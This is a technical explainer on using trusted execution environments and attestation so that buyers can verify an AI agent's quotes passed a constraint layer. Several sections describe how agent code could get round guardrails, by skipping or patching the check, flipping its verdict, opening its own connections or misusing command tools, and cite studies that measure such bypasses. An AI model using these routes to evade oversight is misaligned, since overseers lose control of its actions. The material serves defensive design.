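Writing one ToxicChat reply, checking it once with Llama Guard 3 and producing the report takes about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds without the TEE. Producing the report accounts for only a tenth of the extra second. Jin and colleagues attribute the rest to encryption and to the proxies that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave.

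The percentages are rough because reply times varied widely. The standard deviation for ToxicChat replies in the enclave was 1,663 ms, about twice the measured slowdown. The supplier's price rule needs no filter model and finishes almost instantly, so the 98 ms report would take much longer than the check.

The server cost 0.192 dollars an hour, 18.5 times the 0.0104 dollars for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The ratio is large mainly because the small server costs so little. Over a 30-day month, the larger server costs about 138 dollars and the small one about 7.50. The supplier makes 30 dollars on each part it sells for 100, so five extra sales a month would cover the difference.

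### One report per message, or one report for a signing key

Jin and colleagues' design produces a new hardware report for every input. The alternative is to use the hardware once, to certify a key that then signs many messages. When f starts, it creates a secret key sk and a public key pk inside the TEE, and asks for a report on the public key:

ρ = Attest(m, Hash(pk), n)

Here n is a nonce, a random number that the other party chooses so that it can tell a new report from an old one. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* uses this formula on AMD's hardware, and the certified key signs a list of what each firm's code may do. The supplier's f could use such a key to sign the i-th quote:

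σᵢ = Sign_sk(i, Hash(xᵢ, rᵢ))

The buyer checks ρ once, and after that needs only to check an ordinary signature on each quote.

Tsyrulnikov's draft standardises receipts of this kind. Each one contains a running number and hashes of the model, the request, the reply and the hardware report. A signature on the receipt does not prove that the key ever belonged to a TEE, so the supplier could sign cheap quotes on a laptop and attach a genuine report about its enclave. To prevent this, the draft recommends creating the key inside the TEE, putting the public key into the hardware report, and sending that report with the receipt. The buyer must then check that the key in the report is the one that signed the quote. The buyer can use the running number to spot a missing receipt within a session, but cannot use it to detect quotes that were never numbered.

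Phala uses a similar arrangement in a live service. Its hardware report certifies a set of keys with an expiry date, and one of those keys signs a receipt for each response. Phala warns in its documentation that a valid hardware report does not by itself verify any particular response.

A certified key can also protect a whole connection. Asad and colleagues describe putting a hash of the TEE's public key for TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, into the report. A buyer who checks the hash knows that the connection ends inside the TEE. This works if the buyer connects directly to the supplier's ordering website, but not if the quote arrives by email or Telegram. The buyer also can't prove to anyone else what the supplier offered, because TLS does not sign individual messages. A buyer who might need that proof in a dispute should ask for signed quotes.

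The main disadvantage of a session key is that f has to keep it in memory. Anyone who copies it can sign quotes on another computer, and buyers will believe those quotes came from version 3 until they stop accepting the key. The key that signs hardware reports never enters f's memory. The 2cVM paper notes that a known physical attack on memory can leak keys used inside an AMD virtual machine, but not AMD's own report-signing key, because a separate chip does the signing. A supplier that owns its server could try this attack. An attacker who takes control of f without copying the key can abuse either design until f restarts, because f can ask for a hardware report on any text.

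Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen key. On Nitro, the certificate attached to a hardware report expires three hours after Amazon issues it, according to AWS. A supplier that always wants a current report for new customers would need at least eight a day. Certificates on reports for individual messages expire too, so the buyer should check each report on arrival and keep a dated record of the result. If it first checks a quote from 5 March on 31 March, the certificate will have expired.

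### The cost of 10,000 messages a day

Spread evenly, 10,000 messages a day is one every 8.6 seconds. The times below multiply published measurements by that number.

| Design | Time for each item | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Report per message, AWS Nitro | 98 ms | 16 minutes |
| Report per message, AMD SEV-SNP | 4.4 ms | 44 seconds |
| Report per message, Intel TDX with a GPU | 1.16 s | 3 hours 14 minutes |
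| Session key, AWS Nitro | 8 reports at 98 ms, 10,000 signatures at 0.024 ms | 1 second |

The Nitro figure comes from Jin and colleagues, and the AMD figure from the 2cVM paper. The Intel figure comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI models on protected processors and GPUs, and includes evidence from the GPU. These figures can't be used to compare the chips' speed, because the AMD test timed only the request to the processor while the others timed longer procedures. The signature time comes from Nguyen and Husain, who timed a full check on a tool call, including signing one log entry. They ran it outside a TEE, but signing alone should take less time than the full check.

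Session keys save very little money at this volume. The Nitro server costs $4.61 a day, or about 0.05 cents a message, whichever design the supplier uses. Even if producing reports occupied the whole machine for 16 minutes, that time would cost about 5 cents.

The difference matters more for bursts of traffic. The 2cVM tests found that AMD's chip handles requests for reports one at a time, and when ten arrived together, the last took 44 ms. If the supplier sends a new quote to 10,000 customers at once and Nitro also produces reports one at a time, the last customer waits 16 minutes. A session key could sign all the quotes in about a quarter of a second. Signatures are also smaller than reports. The report in Jin and colleagues' sample conversation is 6,484 characters long, so 10,000 messages a day would need about 65 megabytes of reports, while a signature in Tsyrulnikov's format takes 64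 bytes.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents and their constraint layer together in an AMD virtual machine. Omega attests the platform, the model and the agent once, which takes about 25 seconds, and keeps those measurements. For each request it adds hashes of the input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 200 ms. The researchers used an automated prover to show that, if the hardware reports are sound, a valid report guarantees that a genuine Omega system computed the result. However, the prototype they timed lacked the internal barrier meant to keep agents away from the constraint layer.

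One report per quote is usually better for the parts supplier, since it adds only a tenth of a second and leaves no signing key in f's memory to steal. A session key is better for long conversations between agents, or for sending a new price to every customer at once. The supplier could combine the two methods by signing routine messages with a session key and requesting a full hardware report only for binding offers.

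## Check the evidence and decide which constraint layers to accept

The buyer now holds a price quote of 100 dollars a unit, a hardware report and some certificates. Jin and colleagues' checker verifies the signature chain, the measurement and the hash of the message. A buyer who thinks the supplier might cheat also has to check the firmware, the age of the report and the connection it came through. The buyer verifies the signature first because, until then, the supplier could have made up every other field.

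| Step | What the buyer checks | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate chain | The certificates lead to a root key from Intel, AMD or Amazon | A report signed with the supplier's own key |
| 2. Firmware and revocation | The firmware is recent enough, nobody has withdrawn the certificates and debug mode is off | A genuine chip with a known security hole |
| 3. Nonce | The report covers a random number that the buyer has just sent | An old report from before the supplier removed the rule |
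| 4. Measurement | m equals a reference value | An edited rule |
| 5. Message hash | The hash of the request and quote equals the one in the report | A genuine report attached to a different quote |
| 6. Connection | The key in the report is the one that protects this connection | A report relayed from another machine |

The buyer has to get the root key directly from the chip maker or cloud company. If it accepts one from the supplier, the supplier can create a root key of its own and sign a complete chain beneath it.

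A valid chain shows only that the chip is genuine, so the buyer also sets the oldest firmware version it will accept and downloads the maker's list of withdrawn certificates. These lists can be out of date. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that someone first has to report a compromised machine to the maker, and the maker may take time to act.

### Old reports and wrong quotes

Suppose the supplier ran version 3 on 1 March, saved a report and removed the rule the next day. The saved report is still genuine. To catch this, the buyer sends a nonce n with its request x, and the program f hashes it together with the request and the reply r:

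d = Hash(n, x, r)

If the buyer's own calculation gives the same d, the TEE signed the report after the buyer chose n. The same comparison detects a report that belongs to another quote. If f hashes only x and r, the buyer can put a random reference number in its request to serve the same purpose as n. Without that number, an old report for "Quote for 500 units" would fit any later request with the same wording.

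A nonce works only if the customer sends it first, which doesn't happen when a supplier sends a new price to 10,000 customers. The IETF architecture allows two alternatives. One is a signed timestamp, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. The other is an epoch ID, a value that a separate service sends to both sides at regular intervals. The TEE includes the latest value in its report, and every customer can check that it is current. Customers should accept the previous value for a short time, in case the value changes while a report is in transit.

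Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried several of these checks on a security chip simulated in software. When Sokolov changed the recorded hash of the model, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched. A replayed report failed the nonce check, and a forged record of the agent's action failed because its hash was wrong. The test used one case of each kind and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows only that the checks work together as designed.

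Sokolov calls a stale report "expired" and a wrong measurement "contested." A buyer should treat these failures differently. It can request a new report if the first is stale, but a fresh report with the wrong measurement means the supplier is running a different program.

### Reports relayed from another machine

A supplier can pass the checks on the chip, nonce and measurement even though the buyer is talking to the wrong computer. The supplier runs version 3 in a rented TEE and puts a laptop between the TEE and the buyer. The laptop forwards the buyer's nonce to the TEE and passes the genuine report back. If the buyer then trusts the whole conversation, the supplier can send any price from the laptop.

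This trick fails if every quote needs its own report, because the laptop cannot get a report for a quote that version 3 did not release. The trick is still dangerous when one report covers a whole conversation, or when the buyer's requests contain secrets such as its production plans. In those cases, the report has to include the key that protects the connection.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an attacker needs for such a relay. An outsider must obtain the credentials that identify the service, such as the secret key behind its website certificate. A dishonest supplier already has these because it owns the website. Its customers therefore depend on the key in the report, and should check in f's source code that f creates that key itself and never releases it.

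Even a key created inside the TEE can leak. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that send the report during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. Sardar and colleagues used an automated prover to test seven ways of tying the report to the handshake, and all seven allowed relays by an attacker who had learned the server's key. The flaw got a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and at least one company, Privasys, has since stopped using the method. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, and argue that it must cover a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection.

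How worried the buyer should be depends on how easily such keys leak. Sakurai argues that if the software in the TEE has no bugs, stealing the key requires physical access to the machine. Sardar and colleagues reply that a key can also be guessable. They point to a fault that could cause some AMD processors to return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success, but they do not claim that anyone has used it to break a real system.

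TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, reduces the damage from a stolen key. Its report covers the temporary key that the server creates for each connection, and the client's computer withholds its data until the report passes. A key stolen earlier therefore doesn't help an attacker.

The report also leaves out who physically controls the machine. Two servers running the same f give the same measurement, even if one is in Amazon's data centre and the other is in the supplier's basement. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The buyer compares that identifier with the one in the hardware evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The design helps if a cloud company signs the certificate, but a buyer who distrusts the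 supplier has no reason to trust the supplier's certificate for its own basement.

### Who does the checking

The IETF architecture names the parties involved by their roles.

| Role | What it does | In the supplier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The server running f |
| Endorser | Confirms that the hardware can be trusted to produce evidence | Intel, AMD or Amazon |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The supplier, or someone who has rebuilt version 3 |
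| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy | The buyer's software or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The buyer |

One party can hold several roles. The buyer should find out which ones the supplier holds, because a supplier that chooses the verifier and writes its policy is in effect checking itself.

The architecture describes two common arrangements. In the passport model, the supplier sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed verdict and shows that verdict to each buyer. In the background-check model, the supplier sends the evidence to the buyer, who passes it to a verifier. The buyer can also run the verifier itself.

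A passport suits a supplier with 10,000 customers, because one verdict can serve them all and each buyer needs only the verifier's public key to check it. It also keeps details of the machine, such as outdated firmware, from customers who might exploit them. But the verdict can go out of date after the verifier issues it, so the buyer has to rely on its expiry date. The buyer also needs to know which policy the verifier applied, because a verdict of "passed" means little if the supplier's policy accepted any measurement.

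A background check lets the buyer choose the nonce and the policy. A buyer placing a large order is better off running its own verifier, since checking a report takes only milliseconds.

### Where the reference value comes from

The measurement is a string of characters, and the buyer can't tell from it what the program does. If the supplier just emails the buyer the expected string, a matching report shows only that the server is running whatever program the supplier chose.

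The best link between the string and the program is a reproducible build, a way of compiling software so that the same source code always gives an identical file. Anyone can then download the source of version 3, build the image and compare the hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this test because they record the build time or fetch the newest version of a library.

When a build is hard to reproduce, the operator can compile the software inside a TEE. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes a system that does this and produces evidence that a file came from a particular snapshot of the source code. The buyer doesn't have to rebuild anything but must trust a TEE for the build as well as for the running program.

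Someone still has to read the source of everything in f. A buyer without programmers could rely on an auditor or trade association that reads the code, rebuilds it and signs the hash. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to trust a wider community of researchers and testers to judge which layers are good.

A supplier might also show the auditor an honest version 3 but give one buyer the hash of a different program under the same name. A transparency log, which is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed, makes this risky. If the buyer accepts only hashes in the log, the supplier has to list the second program too, where the auditor can find it. The log doesn't stop a supplier from listing a bad program, so it protects buyers only if someone reads the entries.

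### When the supplier ships an update

Suppose that on 12 March the supplier discovers that version 3 ignores the currency, so the rule would allow a quote of 100 Canadian dollars, which is worth well under 100 US dollars. The supplier fixes the bug and releases version 4 with a new hash. A buyer whose software accepts only the old hash now rejects every quote. This is correct, because the buyer can't tell from the new hash whether the supplier has fixed the rule or removed it.

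The buyer therefore needs a way to add new hashes to its list:

- It could accept any version that the supplier has signed. Trade would continue without a break, but the supplier could sign a version 5 with a floor of zero, and every check would pass.
- It could also require an entry in a transparency log. Version 5 would then leave public evidence, though the buyer might find it only after paying 100 dollars.
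- It could wait until someone independent has rebuilt and read the new version. This is the safest choice, but sales stop in the meantime unless the supplier gives notice and keeps version 3 running.

The buyer also needs to take old hashes off the list. If it still accepts version 3 in April, the supplier can go back to that version and exploit the currency bug. A few days of overlap between versions should be enough.

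Firmware updates do not change the hash of f, but they can change the key that signs reports, so Sakurai ties certificates to the processor's identifier instead of that key.

### Two deployed schemes

Cohere, which sells language models, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted that runs a model inside TEEs. The service protects the customer's data and does not enforce a constraint layer, but the checks are largely the same. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how they work. The customer installs a small program, the Cohere proxy, on its own computers, and the proxy sends nothing until the evidence has passed.

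If the service runs on AMD chips, the proxy does a background check by sending a nonce, receiving the raw evidence and verifying it against AMD's certificates. It relies on an Nvidia service to check the GPU. The proxy then compares the measurements with the expected values in a policy, and installs a new policy only if the release carries a valid signature linked to a public transparency log.

On Intel chips, Cohere uses the passport model. An Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The token contains the name and hash of the policy the service applied, so the proxy can see which policy the server passed. Intel also offers evidence that the service runs unmodified code in its own TEEs.

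In both cases, the report covers an encryption key created inside the TEE. The proxy encrypts each request with that key, so the company's other servers can pass the request along but can't read it. This is the connection check from step 6. Each response also comes with a certificate, which Cohere describes as proof of the policy, the processors and the software. That description doesn't include a hash of the request and response, so a customer who might later need to prove what the model answered should ask for one.

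Cohere writes the software and the policies, and supplies the proxy that applies those policies. It says the server software is open source and reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild it and compare the measurements. A cautious customer should also inspect the proxy, since it could be written to report that any evidence had passed.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's system for running AI requests from its devices, relies more on the public log. Apple commits to publishing every production version of the server software in a log from which it cannot remove entries undetected. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged version can read it. Apple also rules out special access for its own staff, even during a serious breakdown, and any way to load extra software on a running server.

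Users of this scheme still depend on Apple for nearly everything, because Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and supplies the device that checks them. The log lets outside researchers see what Apple runs, but users still have to trust Apple about the hardware. Cohere's customers can rely on AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which have less reason to hide a fault in Cohere's service.

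### A valid report for a weak filter

A filter model can miss much of what it should catch even when the evidence that it is running is perfect. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about certificates for running programs, which prove that a trusted program is connected but don't guarantee what it will do next.

Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of their two constraint layers. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are bad) and recall (the share of bad items that the layer catches):

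F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Constraint layer | Looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 | Good items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 11% |
| Loki | False claims | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 39% |

A counterparty sees only the messages that pass the filter, so it needs to know how much less likely those messages are to be unsafe. Llama Guard 3 passed 46% of the unsafe test items and 89% of the safe ones, so a pass cuts the odds that an item is unsafe roughly in half (0.46/0.89 ≈ 0.52). The published figures imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe, as were 13% of those that passed. If 1% of an agent's replies were unsafe, about 0.5% of those that passed would be.

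Loki does better at catching false claims. When a claim passes, the odds that it is false fall by about two thirds. But Loki also flags 39% of true claims, so an operator that blocked everything it flagged would lose many correct answers. Operators will be tempted to loosen such a filter, which is another reason to check that the measurement covers the filter's settings.

These scores come from ordinary test examples, and an operator that tunes its agent against a public filter could get more past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising evidence of a guardrail as proof of safety. They advise users to demand a layer that has done well both in shared tests and against deliberate attempts to break it.

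### Evidence of test results

If a filter's supplier publishes its test scores, the buyer has to trust that the supplier didn't invent them or test a better model than the one it runs. Running the test inside a TEE addresses both problems.

Researchers call this property attestation. It checks for something that many configurations might share, such as a minimum test score, rather than for a particular configuration as ordinary remote attestation does. A trusted authority supplies the reference values for the property. *Laminator* (2024) introduced the first software framework that used TEEs for property attestation of machine learning models. It gives the buyer a bundle of reports and certificates, which the buyer combines into a verified description of the model.

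*Laminator* ran inside a small type of TEE that could not handle large language models efficiently. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, adapted the method to Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. To attest a test, the TEE runs model M, with the tokenizer T that turns text into numbers, on test data D:

score = Eval(M, T, D)

The signed report covers Hash(M), Hash(T), Hash(D) and Hash(score), and includes evidence about the GPU. The buyer checks the signature and the nonce, then the software and the GPU, then compares the model and data hashes with the authority's values. If the operator had used its own set of easy questions as D, Hash(D) would not match the hash of the named test.

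The buyer can then connect the test to a particular message. Suppose one report shows that the model with hash h scored 0.56 on ToxicChat, and another shows that the model with hash h judged this reply. Together they show that the reply passed a filter with that score. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe linking reports in this way for fine-tuning and model replies. The test should cover the whole constraint layer, because a different prompt or cut-off score would change which messages the same model blocks.

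Their measurements added less than 11% to the time of common operations. The main exception was data too large to keep in the TEE's memory. The operator could alter such data on disk, so the TEE has to hash each record as it reads it. This increased the time for one job from 332 minutes to 577. With the same data in memory, the hashing took about 3 seconds. Most test sets for filters are small enough to fit in memory.

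A public test set has another weakness, because a developer can train a filter on the test questions. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), keeps the test data secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor:

1. The auditor and the developer check that the TEE is running the agreed software, then send it their encrypted files.
2. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed score in a transparency log, with the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.
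3. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log.
4. The user receives a reply with a report that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the TEE and $0.12 on a GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days and cost about $58. That may be acceptable for a one-time audit, but it is far too slow for checking every message. They expect TEEs with GPUs to bring the extra cost down to about five times that of an ordinary GPU.

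They also had to compress the model to fit it into the TEE. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on a GPU. Their design lets a developer prove that the compressed model came from the full one, audit the compressed model and then deploy the full one. That proof doesn't show that the two models behave alike, so a buyer should treat the score as the compressed model's and ask for a separate test if the operator runs the full one.

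Each new combination of developers, auditors and data has so far needed its own protocol. *Cove* (2026) aims to make such audits easier to combine when several parties distrust one another. The buyer still has to choose a relevant test, whichever system produces the evidence. For example, a high score for recognising abusive language would not show whether a travel agent's filter can spot a hidden commission.

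## Show that no output goes round the constraint layer

Valid reports on forty quotes cannot rule out a forty-first that skipped the constraint layer. That quote would have no report for a checker to reject, and the customer who received it might never have asked for one. In the Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues, the bot produces evidence only when a user requests it, so most replies come without any, and users have no reason to be suspicious of a reply without it.

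*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when an action can go round the constraint layer. Its system sends each action an agent proposes through a chain of checks, each of which signs a receipt. The last program in the chain carries out the action only if it receives a valid single-use permit. In 2,560 simulated attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four settings such as payments and email, the full system let no harmful action through. Zheng and Yang then stopped requiring every action to pass through the last program, but kept the receipts and permits. An action sent by another route took effect immediately, although every receipt and permit on the normal route was still correct.

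In a smaller test, with one attack for each of the 128 pairs of fault and setting, this change let 24 attacks succeed. No other single change let more succeed. The test used no language model, and the "effects" were entries in a simulated world, so these numbers do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Zheng and Yang also state a general proposition that doesn't depend on these numbers. If any reachable path to an action bypasses the final check, the guarantee fails for that type of action, however well the checked path works.

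### Two ways round the layer

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed complete mediation among their principles for secure systems. It requires a check on every access to every protected object. For the supplier, this means every price offer must pass through the price rule.

Either the agent or the supplier could break this requirement. The agent could get round the rule from inside the TEE, for instance by opening its own network connection. The supplier could get round it by sending a quote from a program outside the TEE. Hardware evidence helps a great deal against the agent, because the barriers that confine it are part of the measured program f. It helps much less against the supplier, because a TEE measures only what is loaded into it.

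### Keep the agent away from the network, the key and the rule

Many guardrails are software libraries that run in the same process as the agent. In *Governed MCP*, Daeyeon Son describes three ways agent code can defeat them: leaving out the call to the library, replacing the library's checking function with one that approves everything, or changing the verdict from "blocked" to "allowed" before the rest of the program reads it. None of these needs a bug in the library, because the agent has the same rights as the check and can undo whatever the check does.

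The program f therefore needs an internal boundary that the agent cannot cross. If the agent can reach the network, it can send a quote itself. If it can reach the signing key, or ask the TEE for a report on text of its choice, it can attach valid evidence to an unapproved quote. If it can write to the layer's memory, it can change the 100 in the price rule to 0 without changing m, because the TEE calculated m when the program loaded.

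The boundary is hardest to maintain when the operator loads a private agent after the measurement. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the layer sits between the agent and its language model. If the supplier's private agent were a program, it could write "We can do 85 dollars" without calling the model and post it through the same network proxy that carries the approved messages. The measurement would not change. Jin and colleagues' advice to admit only text that cannot run as a program would prevent this. The code in f has to enforce that restriction, so that a buyer can read it in the source.

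The advice is not enough if f gives the agent a tool for running commands. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* that OpenClaw, which Jin and colleagues used, gives agents access to files and a command line. A prompt is only text, but one that tells the model to run a particular command can do as much harm as a program. The supplier would have to remove such tools from f or send every use of them through the layer. It would also have to publish the code of the tools it keeps, although data such as stock levels and costs could stay private.

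Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, allows agents to run their own code and relies on the processor to contain them. AMD's chips can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels. Omega gives the highest level to a small monitor and the next to the software that manages agents and applies policies. The agents run below both, and the hardware stops them from reading or changing memory that belongs to the levels above.

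An agent in Omega has no network connection of its own. To use a tool or contact another agent, it sends a request to the managing software, which compares the request with a written policy and either forwards it or returns an error. The policy blocks any tool that it does not name. The supplier's rule would look roughly like this, where ge means "greater than or equal to":

allow if functionIs("send_quote") ∧ ge(argVal(price), 100)

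These policies govern calls to tools and other agents, but not the text that the agent returns to its user. So the supplier would have to make every offer through the send_quote tool, and its customers would have to ignore prices that appear in ordinary conversation.

Omega's report covers the policy set by the agent's provider as well as the user's policy, so a buyer can see which policies applied to its request. The tested prototype lacked the privilege levels that form the internal barrier, so its results are evidence that the policy software rejects forbidden calls, but not that the software would withstand tampering by a hostile agent. Slowdown is unlikely to be the obstacle to adding the levels, since the researchers estimate that they would increase running time by 0.005% to 0.03%.

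*KeyVisor* (2024) proposes new processor instructions that would give a signing key similar protection. A program would hold a handle to the key instead of the key itself, and the processor would let only one process or TEE use that handle. The layer could then sign quotes, but an agent running beside it could not.

The layer must also sign exactly what it checked. Zheng and Yang describe a payment that a gateway approves for "merchant 9". A later program translates that name into a bank account number, and an attacker who controls the program substitutes a different account. The final signature is valid, but it authorises a payment that nobody approved. They tested a system that checked the request at the start and bound the permit to the final action, but didn't check the step in between, and 65.6% of the attacks succeeded. In the supplier's case, a formatting program that runs after the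 price rule could turn 100 US dollars into 100 Canadian dollars. *ZeroGate* (2026) requires the final bytes to stay tied to the decision until the system sends them. The simplest way to meet this requirement is for one program to apply the rule to the finished quote and sign it immediately.

### Close the routes that nobody can list

An operator's claim to have checked every way out of f is only as good as its list of ways out. Son withdrew such a claim about Governed MCP, as described earlier. Of the 16 paths that the rebuilt test found unchecked, ten need no check because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The other six, which include functions named "fetch" and "send_msg", can reach resources without passing the check, and one such function could be enough to send a cheap quote.

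Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, took a more general approach. They identified 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight ways to place controls. A gateway in front of the agent is sure to check only one of the 15, or three if the operator also sends local tool traffic through it. Five kinds escape every placement except one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers tested only four of the 15 kinds and worked out the rest from the designs.

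A control in the kernel can detect nearly every action, but not the content of a message. It might record that a program opened a connection, but it can't distinguish an offer of 85 dollars from one of 100. The supplier therefore needs a price rule to check the quotes on one permitted route, and the operating system to block all other routes. Blocking is easier than checking because it doesn't require interpreting the messages.

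*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares these two kinds of control. A check wrapped around each tool protects only the tools that have been wrapped. An operating system rule that refuses outgoing connections by default also covers tools that someone forgot to wrap, as long as the operating system enforces it correctly. A buyer also needs to know where that rule is. If it is part of f, the measurement covers it. If it is in a firewall elsewhere on the supplier's network, the supplier can open the firewall at any time without changing m.

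Blocking network connections still leaves indirect routes. An agent could save a quote in a file that an email program later picks up and sends. Maloyan and Namiot address this by replacing a list of dangerous actions with a test. An action needs a check if its effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session, or changes something that another party will read later. The system refuses any other action that changes stored data. Their design needs checks at ten points, and their released code implements five.

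### From "no other outputs exist" to "no other outputs count"

Even if f passes all these tests, the supplier can still type "85 dollars" on a laptop and send it. No improvement to f will prevent this, so the remedy has to make such a quote worthless.

Firms already use a version of this remedy to control their own agents. In the strongest design in *aiAuthZ* (2026), only a gateway holds the passwords and keys. The agent refers to each by a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real password or key after approving the request. An agent that gets round the gateway therefore has no password or key to use. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to things an agent acquires while it works, such as a newly created online account, by giving the agent a handle that works only through a broker. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts an agent's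 keys in hardware, limits each key to one service, and can ask a person to approve individual actions.

In the supplier's case, the gateway is also a problem because the supplier would run it and could read the keys. *ZeroGate* gives two ways to achieve complete mediation when someone might abuse a credential. Either a trusted component is the only holder of the credential, or the receiver can verify for itself that a check approved the request. Adding a log entry achieves neither, and the research version of ZeroGate does not yet meet the requirement. A TEE can provide both, because it can create a key that the supplier never sees and prove to buyers that it did so.

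Researchers call this key encumbrance. *Crossroads* (2026) defines it as an arrangement in which a policy governs the use of a key, and the people who obtain signatures from the key never learn it. The key can be in a TEE, or several computers can each hold a share and sign jointly. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, give a formal version for digital wallets. If P is the party asking for a signature, m is now the message (not the measurement), and st is the current state of the system, the policy Γ is a function:

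Γ(P, m, st) = 1 if P may have a signature on m, and 0 otherwise

The program signs m with the secret key sk only if the policy function Γ returns 1. A second function, β, decides whether anyone may replace Γ with a different policy. Buyers need to read both, because a strict Γ gives little protection if β lets the supplier replace it later.

For the price floor, Γ would allow a signature only on a quote of at least 100 dollars. If pk is the public key that matches sk, the argument for coverage has three steps:

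1. Customers accept a quote only if it has a valid signature under pk.
2. Only f can produce that signature, because f created sk and never releases it.
3. f signs a quote only after version 3 of the price rule has approved it.

So every quote a customer accepts has passed through version 3, whether it arrived by email, on paper or through the website. This is weaker than the coverage claim defined earlier, which included every quote the supplier sent. The supplier can still send quotes that have not passed through version 3, but customers will not act on them.

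The buyer can check the second and third steps by reading the source of f and verifying a hardware report that contains the hash of pk. The session key described earlier already provides this much. But the first step is a claim about how other customers behave, which no processor can attest to.

### The bot that had its own account

Staff from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain technology, used the same reasoning to build TEE_HEE, a bot with sole control of its social media account. They wanted to prove that no person was writing its posts. This is usually difficult because whoever sets up an account knows the password and can't prove that they have forgotten it. The bot went live on X on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*.

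Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the program took over the account, running in a TEE on an Intel chip:

1. The researchers gave the program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that it generated itself.
2. It logged in to Twitter through a browser, changed that password too, and linked the Twitter account to the email account it now controlled.
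3. It removed any linked phone number, disconnected all other apps and ended all other sessions.
4. It requested a hardware report containing the name of the Twitter account.

Anyone could rebuild the program from its source, compare the hash with the report, and see that the program requested the report only after changing the password. Since nobody else could log in, anything posted on the account had to come from the program, and the posts needed no individual proofs. The account name served the same purpose as a registered signing key would for the supplier.

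The guarantee had several limits. X could have changed the account or reset its password, and the email provider had similar power. Austgen and colleagues note that a private key gives complete control of a blockchain asset, while web services have looser controls such as password resets. The bot also sent its questions to an outside model service, which the researchers chose to trust. After seven days, the program revealed the passwords to the administrator, who could also switch off the machine at any time. Readers of the source knew when sole control would end, so the release did not undermine the earlier claim, but the proof did not cover posts made after that date.

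The bot's wallet was much simpler to secure. The program created the key inside the TEE and never sent it out, so there was no phone number or old session to remove. Nous Research also suggested the scheme the supplier needs, which avoids the whole password procedure. The bot could sign its posts with the wallet key, and readers could treat only signed posts as the bot's own.

Two related projects limit what an app can do with someone's account. Teleport creates links that let another person post once from a user's account, and a language model checks each post against a rule, such as allowing only friendly posts about cats. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes a magic show whose volunteers had to give an app broad access to their accounts, although the trick needed only one post from each. A TEE limited the app to that one post. In both cases, the owner can still log in and post anything,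 so a reader can't assume every post on the account passed the check.

### One registered key for the supplier

To use this method, the supplier starts f before 1 March. The program creates a key pair and obtains a hardware report on the public key. The supplier then publishes the public key and the report, with a statement that only quotes signed with the matching private key are binding in March. Buyers can rely on this only if several conditions hold.

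The supplier must have only one key. If it gives the rival a different public key whose secret half is on the laptop, both the rival and everyone else will receive quotes with valid signatures. The key should therefore be listed in a public register that shows the same entry to every customer, such as the transparency logs described earlier. The key must also be generated inside f. If the supplier imports an existing key, it may have kept a copy, and the hardware report wouldn't show it.

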